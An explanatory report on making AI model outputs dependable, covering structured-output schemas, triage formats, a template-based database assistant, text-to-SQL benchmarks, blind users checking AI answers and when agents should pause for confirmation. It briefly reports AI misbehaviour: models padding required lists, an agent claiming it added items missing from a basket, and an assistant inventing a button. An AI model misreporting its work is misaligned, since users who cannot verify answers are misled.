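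Setting a minimum length for a list can cause a similar problem. *Padding to k* (2026) reports tests in which models had to list all the requests in a document under a schema that required at least a set number, such as three. When the document contained fewer, the eight open-weight models often padded the list. They padded it about a third of the time even on documents they had handled perfectly without a minimum. Allowing "N/A" as an entry, with the minimum enforced, reduced padding from 90.1% to 51.0%. The extra entries were mostly real text from the document, which makes them harder to spot. If a schema required three warnings from Ruth's medicine leaflet, she might hear an ordinary sentence about storage presented as a warning.

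An "unknown" value is therefore necessary but may not be enough. A developer would need to test the chosen model on smudged labels and incomplete letters, and count how often it returns "unknown".

### Whether format rules make a model reason worse

Format rules may also weaken a model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose with structured formats on mathematical word problems and other tasks that take several steps. Reasoning scores fell under format rules, and generally fell further when the rules were stricter. Scores on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of labels often held steady or improved. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases when it had to answer in JSON.

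Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning in its JSON responses. A model generates text from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to help. This can still happen by accident, because Anthropic's system outputs required fields before optional ones. A required answer will come before optional reasoning even if the developer listed the reasoning first.

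Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. He works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation, so he has a commercial interest, but he identified a real flaw. Tam and colleagues had used different instructions for prose and for JSON, and one JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing the tool or the fields. With better-matched instructions, Kurt found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did better with structure on all three reasoning tasks, by between one and four percentage points. Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling for that model but still concluded that structure can hurt performance.

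Two studies from 2026 help explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of blocking tokens. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Better decoding software could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy from the request.

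*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) appears to contradict that last result. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. But the schemas were very different. Lee and colleagues' mathematics schemas had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's required a description of the problem, the known values, the approach, a series of checked steps and a final answer, and Haiku often reached its length limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a much higher limit. When Fan forced it to reply only through a tool call, which in practice left it no room to work through the problem, it scored 10%, against 60% in prose. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way.

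Fan also cites a causal analysis finding that format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. This fits the pattern that a short schema on an easy task reduces a capable model's performance very little, while a long schema on a task near the model's limit can reduce it a great deal.

A fairly well established remedy is to let the model reason first and fill in the fields afterwards. When Lee and colleagues used a second pass to convert a finished prose answer into structured output, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Fan recovered at least 80% of the loss in the two models with the largest losses. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing both steps in one run, with the constraint applied only after the model produces a trigger token. In Anthropic's system, the grammar similarly does not apply to the text in which the model reasons before answering.

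Copying a drug name and a price from a label takes little reasoning, so an invented value is probably a greater risk to Ruth's reorder than this effect. Working out whether her tablets will last over a bank holiday takes more reasoning, so the effect could matter more there.

### Fixed options in health triage

Deciding how urgently someone needs care takes judgment, but the answer has to be one of a few options. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether those options change the result. It responded to a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study made the assistant choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now) and did not let it ask questions.

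In their first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in free prose and 25 times with lettered options. In free prose, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, both Claude models were still right every time, but GPT-5.2 was right 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never.

The second experiment used 60 cases from the original study and six models, and the overall effect went the other way.

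| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Urgency too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, choice of letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original message, prose answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, prose answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style, choice of letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

An earlier version of the paper argued that more natural conversation rescues triage. The current version states that the results do not support this as a general claim.

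The prose answers look worse partly because of how the researchers scored them. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted each prose answer into a letter. In the four emergency cases, every answer they marked too low went into category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though many of these answers advised faster care. One case described possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. No single letter can express that plan. The models also produced new answers for each format, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. The emergency figures also come from only four cases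 covering two illnesses.

About 60% of the prose answers recommended more urgent care if certain things the model had not been told were true, and 37% asked the patient a question. A schema with only one field, for urgency, discards these conditions and questions. A better one might have separate fields for where to go, how soon, what would make the situation an emergency, and what the assistant still needs to ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test such a schema, and no patients took part. The same restriction caused errors in one of their experiments and reduced them in the other, so developers should test each model with the exact options that patients will see.

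### What Ruth should hear

Fields are for software, and Ruth should never hear a curly bracket or the word "null". OpenAI's post includes an example in which a model outputs a nested list of headings and sections, and software turns it into a web page for a gardening business. Ruth needs something much simpler. Ordinary code can put the values into a fixed template, which her phone displays as a card in large type or reads aloud:

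> "I could not read the strength on the box. The rest of the order is amlodipine, 28 tablets, from Hill Street Pharmacy, £3.50 with delivery."

The missing item comes first because a listener may stop paying attention before the end of a list. The code should also hold the order until the dose field has a real value. It is better for code to fill the template than for the model to rewrite the fields as a friendly sentence, because the model could introduce another error, such as changing 28 to 280.

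Prose is still the right form for an explanation, for instance if Ruth asks why the delivery charge has gone up. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Even after the markup was removed, a judging model rated the writing 4 to 16 points lower than ordinary prose. LaTeX is not JSON, but the result gives some reason to generate explanations separately instead of putting them in a field.

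An explanation should also be traceable to its source. Anthropic's system cannot combine JSON output with its citation feature, which links an answer to passages in a document. A developer can work around this by adding a field for the exact words on the letter or label, and code can check that those words appear in the scanned text. When Ruth asks where the £3.50 came from, the assistant can then read her the line.

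## A database assistant that never lets the model produce the number

A schema cannot stop a model from writing £48 when the bill is for £84. Wu describes a way to rule out that error when the correct figure is already in a database. Between 2021 and 2024, he led the work on an assistant for sales staff at Apple, who kept asking the same few kinds of question, such as how many phones a store had sold or had in stock. They could not read SQL, the language used to query databases, and they never saw the queries behind their answers.

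Under Wu's rule, a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. A language model can fabricate, so it may help the manager state her question and may word the reply. Ordinary code does everything in between, including writing the query, which the usual design leaves to the model.

Wu acknowledges that both halves of this design are older. In 2003 Popescu and colleagues proposed that a system refuse every question outside a class it could answer correctly, and NaLIR, a research system from 2014, showed users its interpretation of a question before running the query. Wu adds a language model in front of these mechanisms and keeps it out of the later steps.

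### Four roles

| Role | Job | May it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Turns the manager's words into fields and leaves unknown ones empty | Yes |
| Elicitor | Chooses what to ask her next and words the question | Yes |
| Grounder | Decides whether the fields add up to a question the system can answer | No |
| Compiler | Turns the confirmed question into a database query | No |

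The grounder works from a pool of a few thousand templates, which are questions with gaps for details such as the product, the kind of store and the city. For each template, someone who knew the database recorded which table holds the data, which columns match the gaps and how to add up the figures. Choosing the right table was most of the work in this database, and a person did it once for each kind of question, so no model had to do it when a manager asked one.

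The grounder must return either a question or an explicit failure for every input. Wu argues that even an accurate language model cannot meet this requirement, because the surrounding software cannot distinguish the model's failures from its answers. The compiler must always produce the same query for the same question, so anyone who later doubts a figure can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question alone.

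### From "sales" to a figure

Suppose a manager types "sales". The interpreter records that she wants a sales figure and leaves the other fields empty. No template can be filled with that alone, so the grounder reports a failure and the elicitor prompts her for more details. In the Apple system, a formula based on the conversation and the user's past questions predicted which detail to ask for, and the language model only worded the request. If the prediction was wrong, the manager had to deal with one irrelevant question.

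She replies that she means phones, in Riverton, at premium-tier and standard authorized stores. The table combines two of Wu's examples to show how the fields change.

| Field | After her first message | After her second | After her third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | sales | sales | sales |
| Product | empty | phones | phones |
| City | empty | Riverton | Riverton |
| Kind of store | empty | premium-tier and standard authorized | premium-tier |
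| Grounder or consistency check | incomplete | inconsistent | answerable |

Her second message has no single correct answer, because a store can belong to both classes. Suppose the premium-tier stores sold 3,000 phones and the standard authorized stores sold 2,500, and both totals include the same 900 phones sold by stores in both classes. Adding the totals gives 5,500, while counting every store once gives 4,600. A model writing the query would choose one method, and the manager would have no reason to suspect there was another. The Apple system could detect the conflict because it stored the two classes as separate values and had a rule that they overlap. It named both classes and asked her to take one at a time.

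She picks premium-tier. The fields now match a template. Before running anything, the system asks whether she means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" If she agrees, the compiler builds the query and the database does the arithmetic. She receives a figure for each store, and in this invented example the figures add up to 3,000.

The loop has one more outcome. If she asks why sales fell, no template fits and further questions won't help, so the system offers the nearest questions it can answer. Wu thinks most systems omit this branch. Without it, users learn what an assistant can't do by getting wrong answers.

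### Declining without a confidence score

Suppose the manager needs ten figures for a meeting and her assistant is right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 20%. To find the wrong ones, she would have to send all ten to an analyst, as she did before she had an assistant. If another assistant answers six correctly and declines the other four, she only has to send those four.

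The choice depends on how much harm a wrong figure does. TrustSQL, a 2024 benchmark that Wu cites, lets its user set a penalty for wrong answers. In a simple version, a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*:

average score = share right − *c* × share wrong

The first assistant scores 0.85 − 0.15*c* and the second scores 0.60, so the second is better once *c* passes about 1.7. If the second assistant could answer only two questions in ten, *c* would have to pass about 4.3. Refusing is therefore a good policy for this manager only if the templates cover a fair share of her questions.

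Her second assistant uses *structural abstention*, in which a system declines any request it has no way to represent. The more common approach, which Wu calls statistical abstention, is to generate an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and withhold it if the estimate is low. This can cover far more questions, but only if the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones.

Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested such an estimate in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* They work for Numberz.ai, and the score they examined comes from a production system. GPT-5.1 answered each question five times in BIRD, a public test with 1,534 questions covering 11 databases. Of the answers they scored, 72.9% were right. The original score combined several checks, using weights its designers chose by judgment. Filtering answers by this score withheld 43.7% of the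 wrong ones, but also 35.7% of the right ones.

A revised rule relied mainly on whether the five attempts agreed. It withheld only 8.3% of the right answers and 37.3% of the wrong ones. The answers it passed without a warning were right 83.6% of the time, just below the 85% the manager started with. On Spider, an easier set of questions not used to design the rule, the answers passed without a warning were right 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for all answers. These percentages are uncertain because another model judged which answers were correct. When Venkat and Anjali rebuilt that judge, GPT-5.1's measured accuracy on mostly the same BIRD answers rose to 82.6%.

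Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all five attempts share. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with someone asking how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213. The query misses the other sites because staff stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only in each site's code. A template could contain the same mistake, but its author would only have to learn about the column once.

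### Where a wrong figure can still get through

Wu concedes that a badly written template is a silent bug. Everyone who asks the question it covers gets the same wrong figure, stated confidently. But the error is in one place, and correcting it there corrects every later answer.

He also concedes that users may agree without reading carefully, but in his example even a careful reader could confirm the wrong query. The confirmation about Riverton gives no dates, so the manager might mean last week while the system reports yesterday. It also doesn't specify whether "sales" means phones or money. Wu warns that for financial reports, a confirmation that omits the accounting basis is worse than none because it creates false assurance. By that standard, the Riverton confirmation needs a time period and a unit.

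Some of the system's other behaviour fits the rule poorly. When a user typed "phone sales in Riverton", the system immediately gave a figure for a date she had not mentioned, although the general loop calls for a confirmation first. It could also fill in a missing city from a user's past questions, which is sensible for someone who nearly always asks about one city, but she can only catch a wrong guess if she sees it. The grounder also chose among templates partly by how similar their sentences were to hers, so it could choose one that was close but wrong, and she would have to catch the error at the confirmation step.

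An error can also enter in the reply, because Wu's rule lets a model word the answer once the figure is known. A model that miscopied the figure would break the rule. The Apple system avoided this by inserting the result into a fixed sentence, as with the card for Ruth's tablets.

The biggest drawback is limited coverage. Engineers had to write every template, so the pool grew at the pace of their work rather than in step with users' questions. Wu regrets that the team never counted how often the system answered directly, asked for more information or declined, so readers can't tell how often managers met a refusal. He also publishes no accuracy or adoption figures, and he is the sole author of this account of his own project. He knows of no study that tests his central claim that failures users can see are better than fluent mistakes. He proposes giving the same questions to both kinds of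 system and counting how many errors users notice.

### The design that replaced it

Wu's team also built two assistants in which a model wrote the query. For the first, they trained a model on tens of thousands of questions and queries that the template system had produced in use. The second was an agent that called tools to look up store names and dates, wrote SQL, ran it and summarized the result.

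| | Template system | Trained model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | Those in the pool | More | Most |
| Typical failure | Declines openly | Fluent wrong answer | Fluent wrong answer |
| Same query every time | Yes | For a given version of the model | No |
| Record of how it reached the answer | Complete | None | Partial |
| What became of it | Ran for about two years | Never deployed | Successor to the template system |

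The trained model handled common questions well enough to use, but nothing distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and the team never deployed it. The agent was slower and could reach the same answer in different ways, but the team was moving to it by the end of the project.

Wu thinks this history supports his argument, because the agent left the arithmetic to the database and its tool calls provided a partial record. That seems too generous, since a model that queries the wrong table affects the returned value just as much as one that adds badly. Wu's own comparison lists a fluent wrong answer as the agent's typical failure. The team kept the arithmetic out of the model but gave up the stricter rule in exchange for coverage. That may have been the right choice for its users, but without accuracy figures for either system, we can't tell.

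### How well models now query company databases

The case for the rule is weaker if models rarely write a wrong query. Wu cites Spider 2.0, a test built on industrial databases, where an agent solved 21.3% of tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider. That result is badly out of date. The leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page has shown a top score of 90.3% on one version, Spider 2.0-Snow. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on that version was 96.7% in late September, up from 23.8% when it came out.

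At 96.7%, the manager's ten figures would all be right about 71% of the time, up from 20%. But the scores are doubtful. Only 121 of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow have a published reference query, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that 62.8% of those queries were wrong. A system can therefore lose points for a correct answer or gain them by reproducing a mistake.

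Accuracy is much lower on private data. BEAVER takes its questions from the query logs of private databases, and *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 10.8% on BEAVER's current release, using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined how systems fail there, using an older open model that was told which tables and columns it needed. The best method answered 12.7% of questions correctly, and on 63.6% it wrote a valid query that returned the wrong result. A user who never saw the query would have received about five such wrong answers for every right one.

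A newer model does better on another demanding test but still fails most of the tasks. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data company TextQL, simulated a New York food-delivery business with 235 tables of records. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models, scored at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the 210 tasks. Many of those tasks involve forecasting or catching fraud, which is far harder than finding last week's phone sales. But the simulated records were tidier than real ones, with no outdated tables that contradict the current ones. None of these tests measures how often a current model would get the manager's routine questions wrong, so her company would have to try it on its own database.

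### From figures to payments

Wu extends the rule to assistants that act. A component that can fabricate may influence which action the assistant proposes, but never which action it executes. When Ruth says "pay the gas bill", the model can propose a payee and an amount. Fixed code checks that it supports such a payment, tells her the details, waits at an approval gate for her to say yes, and makes exactly that payment. If she asks to spread the bill over six months and the code has no such action, the assistant must decline rather than improvise something similar. Wu has not built a system like this and offers the extension as a hypothesis.

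The rule has a gap that doesn't show up in his database example. The manager's figure came from records without passing through the model, but the model reads the amount on Ruth's bill from a photograph and passes it to the code. If the model reads £84 as £48, Ruth will agree to £48 because she can't see the bill, and the code will pay it. To keep the rule, the code would need to fetch the amount from the supplier's billing system, and the model would only work out which bill she means. For a plumber's handwritten invoice, which has no such record, the assistant could at least tell Ruth that it read the amount from a photograph and could not check it.

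Questions about Ruth's own bank account suit the design better. "How much did I pay for gas last winter?" has an exact answer in the bank's records. She probably asks only a few kinds of question about her money, so a modest set of templates might cover most of them. The confirmation could replace "last winter" with dates.

Refusals would harm Ruth more than the manager, though, because she has no analyst to ask instead. If the assistant has no template for telling her whether a hospital letter needs a reply this week, and so declines to answer, the letter may go unanswered until the appointment has passed.

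## Blind users: relying on answers that cannot be checked by eye

Ruth has no analyst to ask when her assistant fails, and many blind people who use an assistant every day are in a similar position. They photograph labels, letters and appliances with Be My AI, a feature of the phone app Be My Eyes, which describes the pictures and answers questions about them. They also ask ChatGPT for help with computer problems. Checking any of these answers takes time or someone else's help.

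*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of ordinary use. Eleven blind people tried Be My AI on five laboratory tasks, used it in daily life for ten days, and then talked with the researchers about their conversations with it. The researchers collected 418 interactions in all. In one, Be My AI gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, and the participant knew the salad could not be that old. Other participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. Participants counted most of their interactions as successful, but this result is hard to interpret because a person who can't tell that an answer is wrong will count it as a success.

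### Four ways to check an answer

The easiest check is to compare the answer with something the user already knows. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people about using AI for things they would once have asked another person to do. One participant had caught a wrong measurement because they knew the subject. But people often turn to an assistant because they lack that knowledge, so this check tends to fail when they most need it. Some people test a tool on a familiar object first. That tells them little about harder cases, since an app that reads a flat cereal box correctly may still misread a curved bottle.

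Checking an answer with a second tool can help, though few people do so systematically. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, interviewed 15 blind people about using AI to follow product manuals. Twelve started with one app and switched if its instructions were incomplete or confusing. Only two routinely photographed the same page with several apps and acted when the results matched. If the results differed, the user still did not know which was right, and some people gave up after repeated checks.

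Asking the same tool again is a quicker but weaker check. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price on the label was $69.99, and Be My AI corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had re-examined the photograph or just repeated the price he suggested. A neutral request to read the price again would have been a better test, because it would not have supplied the expected answer.

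Touch works well for checking shape and position, but it cannot confirm a printed price, and it can mislead. Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed a man who, while assembling a utility cart, thought a part fitted until later steps felt wrong. A sighted volunteer confirmed the mistake, and the man had to start again. Another interviewee searched a product for a button that the AI had invented. She could have confirmed a real button as soon as she found it, but to rule one out she had to keep running her hands over the whole surface. She began to doubt herself before she doubted the instructions.

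Some designers have tried to make touch more useful as a check. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, put a map on a laptop trackpad that vibrates when a finger enters a building and speaks the building's name. Users can also ask an assistant questions aloud. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and some used their fingers to check what the assistant had said about where places were. Before the study, the assistant had answered 83.0% of 393 test questions correctly, so there were errors to catch. Because the assistant and the touchable map use the same data, users can catch the assistant misreading the map but can't use this check to find out that the map is out of date.

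The remaining option is to ask a sighted person. The people who used AI with product manuals estimated that they finished without human help only about 10% of the time. Help is not always available when they need it, and its quality varies. Be My Eyes also connects users with sighted volunteers, one of whom kept saying "press that one...no, the other one". Some users hung up and called again, hoping for someone better. Several preferred the trained agents at a rival service, Aira, but Aira charges after the first few minutes.

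Dey and colleagues point out that a relative who misreads a label can look again, admit to being unsure and take responsibility for the mistake. An assistant may give the same wrong answer with full confidence. But using an assistant spares blind people from constantly asking their families for small favours, and lets them keep some matters private from people they know. It can also mean sending a photograph of a bank card or a medical form to a company whose handling of it they can't easily inspect. One participant had been wary of this at first but said that "convenience kind of wins".

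### What people choose to check

Blind users don't check every answer. In the diary study, participants relied on Be My AI for low-stakes questions, such as those about food and clothing. One asked about colours more than once, especially blacks, greys and navies, to see whether the answer stayed the same. Participants were more cautious about directions and distances, and some went to a sighted person about medicines. The people Dey and colleagues interviewed also preferred human help with financial, medical and navigation matters.

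Whether people check an answer depends on the task as well as the stakes. Participants in the diary study checked text less often than locations or descriptions, and generally accepted a reading that matched what they expected. One assumed that the app "would not invent information" printed on a package. Accepting any reading that seems plausible is risky for Ruth, because £48 and £84 are both plausible gas bills.

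Users who save checks for important matters also need to know in advance what is important. Ruth may mistake her supplier's final notice before court action for an advertisement and skip the check. Dey and colleagues propose a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, which could be switched on by the user or triggered automatically by the context. It would help Ruth with this letter only if it were triggered automatically.

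### Why long prose is harder to hear

A sighted reader can skip to the number in a paragraph, but a screen-reader user has to listen to what comes before it or search for it with keyboard commands. In the diary study, participants typed or dictated a median of 10 words per interaction and got back a median of 160. Be My AI also described the whole photograph before it accepted a question, so a participant looking for her keys first had to listen to a description of everything else in the picture.

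For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who used AI tools every day and also took computer problems to online forums. Five had asked an assistant for separate steps and received paragraphs with several actions in one sentence. A 66-year-old woman said, "By the time I finish the first part, I've already forgotten the rest". Some participants had told the assistant they were blind and still got instructions such as "click the green button".

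Users can also miss a correct instruction in a long answer. One participant in the product-manual study set up a printer without removing a piece of protective tape. Both the manual and Be My AI's version mentioned the tape, but among so many other details that the participant missed it. The printer would not start, and the participant had to wait for a partner to come and find out why.

The amount of detail users want depends on the situation. Participants in the diary study wanted details that would help them picture an unfamiliar room, but only the result when they were in a hurry. One woman looking for her television remote would have preferred the app to report only that it could not see the remote, so that she could take the next photograph. Another participant suggested a "hurry button".

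### Structure as a spoken sequence

Putting the same information on a visual card does not solve this problem. A large-print card may suit Ruth, who can read a headline with her magnifier, but its layout does not help someone who hears it one item at a time. If the screen reader reads all the labels before the values, the listener has to match them from memory. An AI tool caused a similar problem when it mixed together the columns of a two-column manual. The user realised only after noticing that at least four steps were missing.

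Visual structure can add to what a listener has to hear. The forum users heard usernames, dates and announcements such as "heading level 2" between the parts they wanted, and a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes. Headings and lists still help if the screen reader can jump between them. Developers therefore need to design the order in which a screen reader reads the output and how users move through it, as well as the fields.

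The assistant should give the answer first, then further detail if the user wants it. When one participant in the diary study tried to read a large restaurant menu, the app kept leaving out sections. She suggested that it list the sections, such as starters and desserts, and then ask which one she wanted to hear. Such a list would be short and would make a missing section easier to notice. If the essential fact is missing, the assistant should say so first, as in the message about Ruth's tablets.

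Instructions should give one action at a time. Users interviewed by Padma Reddy and colleagues wanted each step to include the direction of the movement and a sound or feeling that would confirm it had worked. They also wanted to know how to hold the object before they began, because they can't tell which way "left" is until they know which side faces them. Many assistants describe where something is in the photograph, such as "top left of the image", but some participants in the diary study would rather hear where it was in relation to their own hand.

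Users also need a way back when a step fails. "Try again" does not tell them what to undo, and replaying a long instruction can leave them unsure which parts they have already done. Applied to a heating timer, these requests might produce a step like this:

> "This is step two of four. Turn the dial clockwise until you feel one click. If you don't feel a click, turn it back to the raised mark and try once more. Say 'next' when you feel the click, or 'repeat' to hear only this step."

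Software could build the step from separate fields for the action, the expected sign and the recovery instruction, and wait for Ruth's reply before moving on. The expected-sign field would also need an "unknown" value.

So far these are users' preferences, and none of the studies tested whether the complete format works. Padma Reddy and colleagues did watch seven other blind people use existing AI tools and ordinary manuals to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock. Even with time limits roughly four times what sighted people needed, no participant completed the tasks independently, and participants performed fewer than half of the steps correctly without help. The manuals for the ring light and the timer already gave one action per step, which suggests that splitting up instructions may not be enough. The timer's dial, for example, had markings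 that users could not feel.

These findings may not fully apply to Ruth. The product-manual study excluded people who could use remaining sight or a magnifier, and most of the forum users were experienced with screen readers. Someone who has recently lost her sight might need more help navigating even a well-ordered answer.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Cross-checking several tools by hand takes a lot of work, but software can do much of it. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine images. The images were chosen to be difficult, and included blurred photographs, charts and images that raised questions of taste. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old models, each described every image three times.

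Each participant worked with three images in each of three formats. One format was a single description, and another was a list of all nine descriptions. The third combined the nine into one description that included the alternatives, such as "a marble or glass top", and added a summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one had mentioned. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed unreliable.

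| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or unverifiable claims flagged, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Judged reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the combined version, participants flagged nearly five times as many claims as with a single description. False alarms also rose, but more slowly than correct warnings. Fourteen participants preferred the variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Most found the full list too much to remember when using a screen reader.

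Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more mistakes to find, so the increase does not mean that participants caught five times the proportion of errors. The fall in judged reliability is desirable only because the images were difficult. The experiment included no set of easy images, so it does not show whether the same display makes people distrust accurate descriptions.

Disagreement between descriptions was still a better clue than the ones people used when they had only one description. With a single description, they mostly flagged a lack of detail, and some took cautious wording as a bad sign. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual, although that image was among those with the most factual errors. Disagreement could also mislead people. One participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania in the descriptions of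 a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

The method's main limit is that it cannot expose a mistake shared by all the descriptions, just as five matching database answers could all be wrong in the earlier test. The summary would list such a mistake under "agreements", which one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about.

Suppose three models each misread 10% of Ruth's bills. If their errors are independent, all three will misread the same bill only about once in a thousand. But suppose half of each model's errors come from glare or blur that leads all three to the same wrong figure. They will then agree on a wrong amount for 5% of her bills, and about 6% of the amounts they agree on will be wrong. Relying on agreement therefore lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 6%, although it sounds to Ruth like three separate confirmations.

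A second photograph from another angle might remove the glare, but asking a fourth model about the same picture would not. Chen and colleagues list changing the image as a way to produce variations, but their prototype varied only the models, the wording of the question and the number of attempts. Ruth would not need to hear nine descriptions of a bill. The assistant could tell her it had read the amount as both £84 and £48, ask for another photograph, and hold the payment until it had one.

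### "Just reset it"

One of the people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed was a 64-year-old man who lost his sight at age six and uses JAWS, a screen reader for Windows. He objected to assistants that give confident advice such as "just reset it" when they can't diagnose a problem. He would refuse, because a reset could wipe the settings he relies on, and "getting back to my setup is a whole project". He did not report having lost his settings this way.

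How hard an action is to undo, and therefore how consequential it is, depends on who has to undo it. A developer might reasonably class a settings reset as minor, since it costs no money and a sighted user can restore the settings in a few minutes. But this man needs some of those settings to operate the computer at all, so the reset could leave him unable to reverse it.

Horvitz's calculation can account for this. With the values from Ruth's gas bill, an assistant that is 90% sure the user wants a reset could go ahead for a sighted user but would have to ask this man first.

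A general list of dangerous actions, such as payments and deletions, would probably not cover his case. His list should also include changes to the screen reader, its keyboard shortcuts and the speed of its voice. Before any reset, the assistant should save a copy of his settings and give him a way to restore them that works even if the screen reader stops speaking.

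## When to ask: a model of how often an agent should stop for confirmation

Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time, but in a long task a mistake in one step can spoil all the later ones. If the agent asks the user after every step, she saves little by using it, but if it asks only at the end, she may have to throw away most of its work. Zhou and colleagues looked for the best points in between to stop and ask.

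### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The study began with eight people using existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) for five tasks. The tasks included filling an online basket with pizza ingredients, booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of their first task and only the end result of the other four.

The agents made mistakes in every kind of task. In the pizza task, for example, an agent reported adding items that were not in the basket at the end. Participants usually dealt with a mistake in the same four stages:

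1. Confirm: look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it is wrong, go through the agent's history from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. Correct: tell the agent what went wrong.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let them take control at any moment, but six said that this kind of control left them unsure when to look. Nobody seemed to want to check every step, and one participant said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself".

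Not all agents run for long without a check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### The formula

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the time a task is likely to take. Each step has some probability of being right, and every step after a wrong one is counted as wrong too. The chance that several steps in a row are all right is therefore the product of their probabilities. For three steps at 90% each, that chance is 73%.

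Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is right, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. If each kind of delay takes the same time at every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(*i*, *j*) = C + P(all right) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × D + F + (*j* − *m* + 1) × R + V(*m* − 1)]

The sign Σ means adding up the last part for every step *m* where the first error could be, from *i* + 1 to *j*.

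| Part of the formula | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| C | The time the user takes to check the result after step *j* |
| P(all right) × V(*j*) | The chance that she finds nothing wrong, times the expected time to finish from there |
| (*m* − *i*) × D | The time she takes to look through the steps, one by one, until she reaches the first error |
| F | The time she takes to explain the correction |
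| (*j* − *m* + 1) × R | The time the agent takes to redo the wrong step and those after it |
| V(*m* − 1) | The expected time to finish from the last correct step |

The model omits the time the agent needs to run everything once because that time is the same wherever the checks go. Zhou and colleagues also drop F when they compare schedules, since the user has to correct each error no matter when she finds it.

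V assumes that the agent makes its remaining stops in the best places, so the software has to work backwards from the last step, where there is always a check. It finds the quickest way to finish from the step before, then moves back one step at a time, reusing the answers it already has. In the paper's five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time, the third 90%, and each of the last two 85%. If all goes well, it stops after the second step, when the least reliable part of the task is done, and again at the end.

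### A payment in two steps

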